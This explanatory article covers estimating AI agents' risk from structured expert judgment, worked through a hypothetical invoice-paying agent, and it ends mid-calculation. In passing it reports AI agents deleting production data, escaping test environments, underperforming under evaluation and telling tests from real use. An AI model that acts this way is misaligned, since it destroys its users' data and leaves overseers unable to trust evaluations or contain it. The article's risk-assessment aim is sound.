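# Risk scores for AI agents built from expert judgment before incident data exists

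## What a risk score means before any harm has been recorded

A risk score for an AI agent is a rating of how much harm the agent may do once an organisation deploys it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can change a database, run code or move money, and it may take dozens of steps before a person looks at any of them. A motor insurer can rate a new driver from a long history of claims, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Raters therefore rely mostly on expert judgment, and they find out later, if at all, how good that judgment was.

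### Who needs the rating

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *AGENT-RISK* that insurers, certifiers, the people who approve deployments and the courts that allocate liability all need, before an agent acts, an estimate of the loss it could cause, with the supporting evidence and the uncertainty. The alternative is to learn from the damage. Zhao, Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

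AI developers rate their own models at checkpoints the models must pass before release. In the company frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, the rating determines what happens next. At OpenAI, a "Critical" rating halts further development until specified safeguards are in place. NVIDIA scores models from MR1 to MR5. Engineering teams document the results for an MR1 model, while an independent committee must approve an MR5 model.

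A company that buys an agent or builds one for its own use faces a similar decision, usually with less information. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting what the agent may do until it fits a traditional assessment, which also rules out many of the uses that made the agent attractive.

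Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, found that a few insurers already sell cover for AI-specific failures and that others were rereading their cyber policies after AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments. Regulators also sort systems by risk. Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the EU's rules for a first group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

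### Risk, rates and records

A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank to pay. The company worries that the agent will pay the wrong party and that it won't be able to recover the money. No incident has been recorded.

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm happens and how severe it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. It also cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 account, in which the analyst states what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. EU law similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but this definition does not specify how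 to combine them. Some organisations plot the two on a grid. Where numbers exist, risk is usually calculated by multiplying frequency by severity.

Frequency is measured per unit of use, such as harms per 100,000 invoices for the invoice agent. The invoices that the agent handles are its *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. Counting harms per month would be misleading because an agent that pays 50,000 invoices a month has a hundred times as many chances to make an error as one that pays 500. Aviation also measures failures per unit of use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American limit on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, which is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A *base rate* is how often a harm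 occurs per unit of use across a class of comparable systems.

An *incident* is a recorded event in which a system caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) makes the same distinction, classing near misses as "hazards" and counting financial loss as harm to property. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster and the bank reverses the transfer, the company has had a near miss. But the staff time spent recovering the money is arguably a financial loss, which would make the same event an incident under the OECD wording. The company has to settle such points before it starts counting, because a change in the definition would change the incident rate.

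Zero incidents in a million invoices is good evidence that an agent's incident rate is low, but an empty record is no evidence if the agent hasn't processed any invoices. Public collections of AI incidents can't supply the missing rate because they don't count the tasks that went well. For example, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which shows only what journalists write about. The recorded harms may also come mostly from other kinds of companies. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI, such as one using an agent to process invoices, barely appear.

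Before any incident data exist, an assessor can still express beliefs numerically. A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about a rate before seeing data on it. It covers all the rates that might be true and gives more weight to the plausible ones. When data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts the weight towards the rates that fit them, producing the *posterior*. Risk scientists defend such subjective probabilities by arguing that observed frequencies cannot express incomplete knowledge. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. The width of the range matters to decision-makers because two agents can have the same central estimate even when experts know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other.

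### A band, a rate and a loss

"Risk score" is the common name for three quite different products.

| Kind of score | What it would look like for the invoice agent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or severity band | "High", or 7 out of 10 | Agents with higher ratings turn out no more harmful than agents with lower ones |
| Probability or rate | A number of unrecoverable payments per 100,000 invoices | The count over a known number of invoices lies far from the stated rate |
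| Expected loss | A sum of money lost per 100,000 invoices | Actual losses over a known number of invoices add up to far more or far less |

A band ranks agents by risk, so testing it takes many rated agents with comparable exposure. The test measures *discrimination*, which is how well a score ranks the cases that go wrong above those that don't. One agent's history can hardly refute its band, since "High" is compatible with both a quiet year and a terrible one. Numerical edges change this. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues in which each likelihood level corresponds to a defined range of odds, so a level is a coarse probability and can be tested as one. Developers' release bands mostly have no such edges. Murray and colleagues criticize the company frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself. A "High" from one of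 these frameworks may be a workable instruction about safeguards without being an estimate of how often people will be harmed.

A harm rate is a claim about a single agent, so the agent's own record can count against it. Suppose an assessor estimates that an agent causes 10 harms per 100,000 tasks. If harms occur independently, the chance of it completing 100,000 tasks without causing any is about 1 in 22,000. After such a run, either the estimate was far too high or the company has been missing harms. The same run would be unsurprising at a rate of 0.1 or 0.01 per 100,000, so checking estimates that low takes far more tasks.

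A probability also needs a stated exposure, such as a 10% chance of an incident within the first 50,000 tasks. One outcome can't show whether such a forecast was right, but a hundred outcomes provide some evidence. If 100 agents are each given a 10% chance, about ten should have an incident. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*. A score can be well calibrated without discrimination, which is the ability to rank agents by risk, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an assessor who gives every agent the true average probability is well calibrated but hasn't ranked the agents. If an assessor instead doubles a set of small, roughly accurate probabilities, the ranking doesn't change but the scores are no longer calibrated.

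Expected loss is the rate of incidents multiplied by their average severity. It is expressed in money, which suits insurers and budget holders, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An agent that loses $100 a thousand times a year has the same expected loss as one that loses $100,000 once a year. A few months of records will show whether the estimate for the first agent is about right. Checking the estimate for the second may take many years, because nearly all of the loss comes from events that have not happened yet. The total can also be right by luck if the rate is too high and the severity too low, so it is worth checking the two separately.

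### Numbers that only give an order

Many bands are numbered, but the numbers don't support arithmetic. On an *ordinal scale*, the values give only an order. A 9 is worse than a 6, but by an unknown amount, so it can't be read as 50% worse, and the step from 6 to 9 need not equal the step from 3 to 6. Scores of this type are common. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing what agents do, scores each action along several dimensions, weights the results and normalises them into one "gamma score". Normalising puts the total on a convenient range but does not make it a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of harm.

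When a scale fixes only the order of ratings, averaging them can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers the raters happened to use. Suppose raters score two agents on two factors, giving agent A 9 and 3 and agent B 6 and 5. A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A looks riskier. But the raters could have expressed the same judgment by writing 7 instead of 9, since 7 would still be the highest rating. A would then average 5, and B would look riskier.

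Murray and colleagues argue for numerical estimates over verbal ones, partly because a prediction phrased with "significantly" is so hard to falsify, and a team learns little from predictions that can't be shown to be wrong. Touzet and colleagues also value numbers but warn that people tend to give figures too much weight when they look precise. Both points seem right, and both apply to an ordinal score such as 7 out of 10, because it looks like a measurement but is about as hard to falsify as an adjective.

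### Why test results do not supply the missing rate

Developers and buyers test agents before deployment. The failure rates from these tests can be mistaken for the base rate.

Suppose testers send the invoice agent 200 forged invoices and it pays 12 of them, a failure rate of 6%. The rate of harm in use also depends on how many forged invoices arrive, which the test does not measure. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, the agent will make about 6 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. If one in 100,000 is forged, it will make about 0.06. The same test result is therefore consistent with rates of wrong payment that differ by a factor of 100, and some of the payments will be recoverable in either case. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores in general as inputs to a risk model, never as its output.

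Testing on ordinary invoices can miss rare harms unless the sample is large. An agent whose true rate is 100 harms per 100,000 invoices, surely intolerable for most companies, still has a 37% chance of processing 1,000 test invoices without causing any harm.

An agent may also behave differently in use than it did in testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger dangers, separates ability from propensity: proof that a system can complete a task is little guide to when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment lets harm follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test performance and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". In one of its examples, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving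 unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Some models also perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and models can now more often tell a test from real use.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with agents working in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They studied gates, rules that stop or refuse an agent's riskier actions, and compared predictions with live runs. The predictions failed when tests in a shared workspace began from a clean start, and also when the prompt told the agent about the gate. An ordinary test campaign could easily contain such small departures from live conditions.

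*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how to turn questions about what could go wrong into thresholds, repeated test runs and a decision to deploy or block. A bad result can be reason enough to block an agent, but passing the tests does not establish how often it would cause harm. Touzet and colleagues write that analysts would ideally measure every step leading to harm under near-real conditions, or take the figures from past incidents. Neither is available for AI, so they use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from people who know the field.

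## Getting probabilities from experts

Expert elicitation follows a fixed order. An organiser chooses the experts, defines the quantity they will estimate, and briefs them on the evidence and on common errors of judgment. The experts give ranges and then best guesses, discuss their differences and estimate again. An analyst combines the answers and documents how the group reached them. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, allow two weeks to four months to prepare an elicitation and another two to six weeks for one group's estimates, assuming at most 20 to 30 questions.

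### Choosing the experts and the quantity

Seniority is a poor basis for choosing experts. According to Hemming and colleagues, age, publications and peer recommendation hardly predict how well someone will estimate, and the best predictor, past performance on similar questions, is rarely available. They look for people who understand the question and who differ in training and experience. They aim for 10 to 20 experts, though having more than 6 to 12 helps little. Experts' self-ratings may be no better a guide. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), three specialists in motor neurone disease rated their own knowledge. The one who claimed to know most about the two diagnostic tests under study did worst on ten questions with known answers.

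For the invoice agent, the company might invite a payment-fraud investigator, a clerk who handles disputed invoices and an engineer who has run agents on similar work. The vendor knows the agent best but would benefit from a low estimate. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that a preference for one outcome can distort judgments even without an explicit conflict of interest. The vendor could supply evidence and leave the estimating to others.

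Experts need to estimate a quantity that someone could, in principle, count. "Is the agent likely to make a serious payment error?" leaves each expert to decide what "likely" and "serious" mean. A usable version is "Over a very large number of invoices like this company's, with the agent's present permissions, how many per 100,000 would lead to a payment to the wrong party that the company had not recovered after 90 days?" The answer is a long-run rate. The count in the next 100,000 invoices would also vary by chance, so a range for that count would have to be wider than a range for the rate.

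A company may already have data for part of the estimate. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a British health project that needed the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. The project had good data on the current rate and the future population, so the experts estimated only how the rate would change. Similarly, a company that logs the forged invoices it receives can count them and ask experts only how the agent will handle them.

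### Errors the procedure guards against

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. O'Hagan tested it on people attending ten of his training courses. He asked them for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. An organiser who opens by asking experts "Could it be more than 10 per 100,000?" will probably raise their answers.

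The *availability* bias makes an event seem more probable when examples come easily to mind. People underestimate the risk of driving because most car crashes, unlike plane crashes, don't make the news. An expert who has just read about an agent wiring money to a fraudster may overrate the probability of that failure. In SHELF, one of the protocols described below, the organiser counters this bias with a dossier of all the relevant evidence, which the experts read and add to before making any estimates. Hemming and colleagues worry that figures in such material will become anchors, so they withhold it until after the first round. Waiting until then seems safer for the invoice agent, because the dossier would consist largely of test results, which experts might mistake for base rates.

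The probabilities people give also depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. O'Hagan recounts a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people why a car might fail to start. One group assigned probabilities to seven categories of cause. The other group saw only the first three categories and "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities than the first group did. If a company lists five ways a payment can go wrong and puts the rest under "other", the experts will probably give "other" too low a probability.

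Numbers remove only some of the vagueness of words like "likely". O'Hagan asked course participants for an upper limit on how long a taxi ride to Heathrow, normally 33 minutes, might take on a Friday evening. Some had to name a time they were 95% confident the trip would not exceed, others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% limit just name a value they would be surprised to see exceeded.

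### Ranges first, then a best guess

An expert who starts with a best guess is likely to anchor on it and give too narrow a range. The SHELF and IDEA protocols therefore begin with the extremes. In SHELF, each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper bound. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside these bounds. An expert who would believe this should widen the range. The expert then gives the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and then usually the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 90% or 95% ranges because of results like those of the taxi exercise.

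IDEA uses a four-point question. For the invoice agent it would run:

1. What is the lowest plausible rate?
2. What is the highest plausible rate?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true rate lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the new limits are B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 0.6 per 100,000, a highest of 1.2 and a best guess of 0.8, with 60% confidence. For a 90% range, S/C is 1.5, and the limits become 0.5 and 1.4. The method is crude, and for a small rate it can push the lower limit below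 zero, in which case the analyst has to set it to zero. But the expert sees the result and can change it in the second round. Hemming and colleagues keep the fourth question, which asks for the expert's confidence, even though the analyst rescales the answer, because Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010 that experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence.

### Four ways to run the group

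*Delphi* dates from the 1950s and is the oldest of the four protocols. Each expert answers alone and anonymously, usually remotely. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise. This repeats until the answers are close enough, although Soares and colleagues note that studies eliciting single values have set the required agreement anywhere from 51% to 80%. The European Food Safety Authority's version, which asks for probability distributions, needs no such threshold because it fixes the number of rounds and averages the final distributions. Delphi can handle a large, scattered group, and because answers are anonymous, junior experts can't defer to a senior one. But nobody can question anyone else, so misunderstandings may survive. When the Authority first tried its version, O'Hagan writes, the answers showed that experts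 had either not read the emailed instructions or not fully understood them.

In *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts meet, ideally in one room. After they make private estimates, the facilitator displays everyone's distributions and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on a single distribution that describes what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts needn't persuade each other. They can share knowledge freely, and they end with a distribution they can explain and defend.

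A meeting also exposes the experts to group pressure. A forceful speaker may dominate, or the wish to agree may produce a range narrower than the evidence justifies, which psychologists call groupthink. In SHELF, the facilitator must draw out quieter members and challenge a group distribution that is suspiciously narrower than the individual ones. According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to do this competently. But O'Hagan, who developed SHELF with Jeremy Oakley, asks in his article for someone with expertise in elicitation, which seems right given the demands of the job.

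Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods where little is known and experts can learn from one another. They consider these methods less suitable for deciding what to research next, because a consensus can hide disagreement. Both points apply to the invoice agent, since the company knows little and also wants to know which of its uncertainties to investigate.

In *IDEA*, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", the experts first answer the four-point question privately. They then see everyone's ranges under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value high or low. Finally, they answer again privately, and the analyst averages the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated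 the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's first answer was so high that the group average was 10.16, although everyone else had answered 0.50 or lower. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, revised their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. IDEA also works remotely on a modest budget, and Murray and colleagues chose it for their AI risk models.

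*Cooke's classical model*, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance on a test instead of their reputation. Experts estimate the quantities of interest and also answer "seed" questions to which the organiser knows the answers. A formula then gives more weight to the estimates of those who did well on the seed questions. The experts don't have to discuss anything. The seed questions need to be similar to the real one, and such questions may be hard to find for a new kind of agent.

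### Combining the answers

Suppose that three experts finish their second round with 90% ranges of 0.5 to 1.4, 0.8 to 2.0 and 1.1 to 3.8 unrecoverable payments per 100,000 invoices. The simplest way to combine them is to average the end points. This is a form of *quantile averaging*, a quantile being the value below which a given share of the probability lies. IDEA normally uses the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.8 to 2.4. When experts are uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount, the geometric mean fits better:

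- lower end: (0.5 × 0.8 × 1.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76
- upper end: (1.4 × 2.0 × 3.8)^(1/3) ≈ 2.2

The alternative is to average the distributions themselves, a method that statisticians call the *linear opinion pool*. For any rate x, the group's probability that the true rate is below x is the average of the three experts' probabilities. This requires a full distribution for each expert. A common choice for rates is the lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Here, each expert's curve has 5% of its probability below the expert's range and 5% above it. The first expert puts about 14% on rates below 0.6, and the others put almost nothing there. The average is about 5%, so 0.6 is the lower end of the group's range. The upper end is about 3.0, and nearly all the probability above it comes from the third expert.

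Geometric averaging and the linear pool both give a central estimate of about 1.3 per 100,000, but the linear pool gives a wider range. The top of its range is 5 times the bottom, compared with 2.9 times for geometric averaging.

The two methods give very different ranges when experts disagree strongly. If the third expert says 11 to 38 instead of 1.1 to 3.8, geometric averaging gives 1.6 to 4.7. That range is proportionally no wider than before, and almost all of it lies in the gap between the experts' ranges, where none of them thinks the truth is. The linear pool gives roughly 0.6 to 30. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves the general point for ordinary quantile averages, whose variance does not depend on how far apart the experts are. Ignoring that distance may be acceptable if the experts share one picture of the agent and their guesses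 differ only through noise. But if one expects the agent to fall for forged invoices and another expects the bank to catch them, the company needs to know that they disagree.

The linear pool can also give implausible results. In the trial that Williams and colleagues studied, it produced curves with two peaks, implying that a test would probably detect the disease in about 80% or about 100% of a group of patients but probably not in 90%. No one had a medical reason to believe that. The SHELF discussion led to a single peak for a quantity on which the experts had disagreed widely. A third mathematical rule multiplies the experts' distributions together instead of adding them, so any expert can rule out a value for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

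Whatever the method, the company should keep a record of the exact question, the experts' interests, both rounds of individual estimates, the reasons given and the rule for combining the estimates. O'Hagan criticises one of his own records for leaving out reasons. His group of five agreed on a probability of 0.2 for an event, although only one member had individually given less than 0.25. They had reasons, but the record omitted them, so a reader can't tell whether the change was justified. Such gaps are common. Soares and colleagues cite a review by van Hest and colleagues of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Of these, 23 included expert elicitation, but only four assessments gave specific details of the method.

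### Which methods do better

Nobody has shown that one of the four protocols is best. O'Hagan explains that a proper experiment would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them estimate many quantities in their field whose true values later became known. Williams and colleagues ran a small comparison of SHELF, Cooke's model and an equal-weight linear pool, using the same three experts and ten seed questions. Cooke's model gave the most accurate medians, with a squared-error score of 14.7, against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution. Combining the experts' judgments usually beat relying on one expert, though the best individual's medians scored 24.7, slightly better than the equal-weight pool. The order of the methods could easily change in another group, since there were only three experts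 and one was far off on several questions.

There is more evidence on the rules for combining experts' answers. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares a linear pool of experts' forecasts with the individual forecasts, all made between February and May 2020. The pool ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than that of any expert who had completed at least ten surveys.

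The dispute over quantile averaging is about how wide the combined range should be. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and always a lower variance, and argued that it can give the better forecast. Taylor and Meng likewise consider the linear pool's tendency to spread out a significant drawback. A narrower range is an improvement only if the truth still falls inside it often enough. Cooke tested whether it did, using 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. At the usual 5% threshold, the quantile averages failed in 28 studies and the equal-weight linear pools in 2.

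The linear pools gave vaguer answers, though, scoring 0.49 on Cooke's measure of informativeness against 1.03 for the quantile averages. Weighting experts by performance did well on both counts. Cooke invented a rival method and so has a stake in the debate, but the gap between 28 and 2 is too large for that to explain. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge similar findings from earlier studies but keep quantile averaging for now because it is quick, easy to explain and needs no assumptions about the shape of the curves. For the invoice agent, the range of 0.76 to 2.2 is convenient but probably too narrow, and the company should at least report the three individual ranges next to it.

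### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI agents and the field in which an agent will work, and their time is expensive. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from such experts for one risk model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The researchers therefore tried a language model as a substitute. They first prompted it to analyse a test problem and describe what an AI able to solve that problem could do for an attacker. In a second prompt, they asked for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities that a step in the attack would succeed, then a check for over- and underconfidence, and finally an estimate with reasons. The model answered as five invented cybersecurity professionals, including a "red team operator" who stages mock attacks for large companies, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

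Several results favour the method. The language model could predict from a description which hacking problems took people longest to solve. Its probabilities rose with the difficulty of the problems that the hypothetical AI could handle, and they changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger. When Murray and colleagues based the estimates on a second test of similar skills, the answers changed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The model can also easily be asked the same question again, with no memory of the last attempt. An organiser could therefore ask the questions in a different order and measure the anchoring directly, which is hardly practical with busy people.

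These checks show that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because none of them compares a probability with how often real attacks succeeded. The language model's estimates agreed closely with those of one group of human experts, which is modest support given that there were only two groups. On a full risk model, it disagreed with the human experts. It estimated that an AI with a top score on one hacking test would be much less useful to attackers than the experts expected, because the test consists only of competition puzzles. That argument is reasonable, but nobody yet knows which estimate was closer to the truth. The experiment dates from 2025, and a current model might well estimate better, but its estimates would also need to be compared with outcomes.

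Five invented professionals are also not equivalent to five human experts. Human experts already share many errors. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the mistakes of two of the three experts in their study, which they describe as typical. Five profiles running on one language model have the same training, so they probably share more errors. Averaging their answers can make the result look stable without making it more accurate. If the invoice agent runs on the same model as the estimator, the estimator may also overlook weaknesses the two have in common.

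For now, a company could show the experts the language model's range and reasons for discussion after their first round, but leave its range out of the average. The company should include that range only if the language model passes the kind of test used for people in Cooke's model. The answers to the test questions should have become known only after the language model's training ended, since it might otherwise repeat them from its training data.

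## Testing experts for overconfidence and correcting for it

Nobody knows the invoice agent's true rate of unrecoverable payments, so the organiser can't check the panel's range of 0.76 to 2.2 per 100,000. But the organiser can test the same experts on seed questions with known answers, as in Cooke's classical model. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that such questions exist for any problem suited to expert judgment, because expertise exists only where people have measured something related. For example, nobody measures a substance's toxicity by giving it to people, but laboratories have measured its toxicity in other species.

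The test questions have to come from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens cite studies in which performance on general-knowledge ("almanac") questions did not predict performance on professional ones. For the invoice agent, the organiser might ask what share of misdirected payments a particular bank recovered last year, or how many of 500 forged invoices another agent paid in an unpublished test.

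### Scoring the answers

Suppose the organiser asks the panel ten seed questions, combines the answers by the same geometric averaging that produced 0.76 to 2.2, and finds that five of the ten 90% ranges miss the true value. A calibrated panel would miss about once. Its chance of missing at least five times is the sum of C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k) for k from 5 to 10, which is about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Three misses would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated panel has a 7% chance of missing at least three times.

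A test of ten questions can detect only gross overconfidence. A panel whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has just a 35% chance of missing four or more of the ten.

Cooke's *calibration score* also takes account of where the truth falls inside or outside each range. For every question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values create four intervals, and the analyst counts how often the truth lands in each. The panel's results might look like this:

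| Where the truth fell | Expected share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 5% | 20% |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 45% | 20% |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 45% | 30% |
| Above the 95% value | 5% | 30% |

With N questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analyst calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), which is 10.6 here. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large. It is about 0.014 under a standard approximation, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This differs from the 0.2% above because the approximation is rough for ten questions and the score is based on all four shares instead of just the number of misses, but both figures indicate that the panel is poorly calibrated.

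An expert could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an *information score*, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, extends both ends slightly, and spreads probability evenly over it, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. The score is the average over all questions of Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives to each of the four intervals and r is the probability under the even spread. The true answer affects this score only through the size of the interval, so experts can raise their scores by giving narrow ranges.

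An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, known as a linear pool. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens report that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe.

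Calibration affects the product of the two scores far more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, whereas halving the width of a range adds at most about 0.6 to the information score. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 0.9 for information, and another scores 0.014 and 2.0. The first gets 93% of the weight, even though the second gives much narrower ranges.

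### What the published studies found

Cooke and Goossens collected data from 45 expert panels, on subjects ranging from nuclear accidents to falls from ladders. The performance-weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two scored the same. Equal weights did best in one panel, and the best expert did best in two.

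In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 later studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts, or 26%, had a calibration score above 0.05, a threshold that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would pass. The best expert in a study usually scored at least 10,000 times higher than the worst, and most studies had one or two experts who passed. These were professionals answering questions about their own fields, which is a good reason to test the invoice panel too.

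Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, 1,000 times per study. If the experts had been equally skilled, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the reshuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20, so some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty.

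### The dispute over new questions

The results for the 45 panels are biased towards performance weighting, because the analyst used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. The ideal test would compare the forecasts with the true values of the quantities the study was about, but these rarely become known, so analysts usually set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

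Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review attempts to test whether weighting experts by past performance improves predictions on new questions. Robert Clemen, who first raised the need for such tests, left out one question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the other questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

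Cooke replies that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and get equal weights, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for heads becomes (4/5) × 0.8 + (1/5) × 0.2 = 68%. The omitted tail therefore gets only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, so the combination does worse than equal weights on every omitted toss. Over ten tosses, the likelihood falls to about 1% of what it would have been with equal weights.

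This objection to leaving out one question at a time is sound, but it doesn't establish that performance weights work. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Their combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Cooke and colleagues later examined 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

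Most of that gain came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, more than offset by the extra information. That seems reasonable for many scientific questions, but an organisation worried mainly about overconfidence might prefer the equal-weight pool. The new questions were also seed questions, so the results can't show that an expert who does well on them will do equally well on the real question.

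The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 13 of the questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of those had no weight in some splits and all of it in others. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. With three experts and ten seed questions, the company would probably do better to keep the weights equal and use the questions to test the panel's combined range.

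### Widening the panel's range

Cooke's model changes how much each expert counts but does not adjust anyone's answers, so it is little help if the whole panel is poor. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, Cooke and Goossens found that every expert and every combination of experts did badly. Even the best expert scored 0.0001 for calibration. Colson and Cooke avoid the word "calibration" because engineers take it to mean that the analyst corrects experts as one would correct a scale.

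The company can instead widen the panel's combined range. If the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution, the middle 90% of the probability extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre, and the middle 50% extends 0.674. The panel's "90%" ranges contained the truth only half the time, so they were really 50% ranges. To turn one into a 90% range, the analyst stretches it on the log scale by 1.645/0.674, or 2.44 times:

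- The centre is √(0.76 × 2.2) ≈ 1.29 per 100,000.
- The upper end is 1.70 times the centre, and 1.70^2.44 ≈ 3.65.
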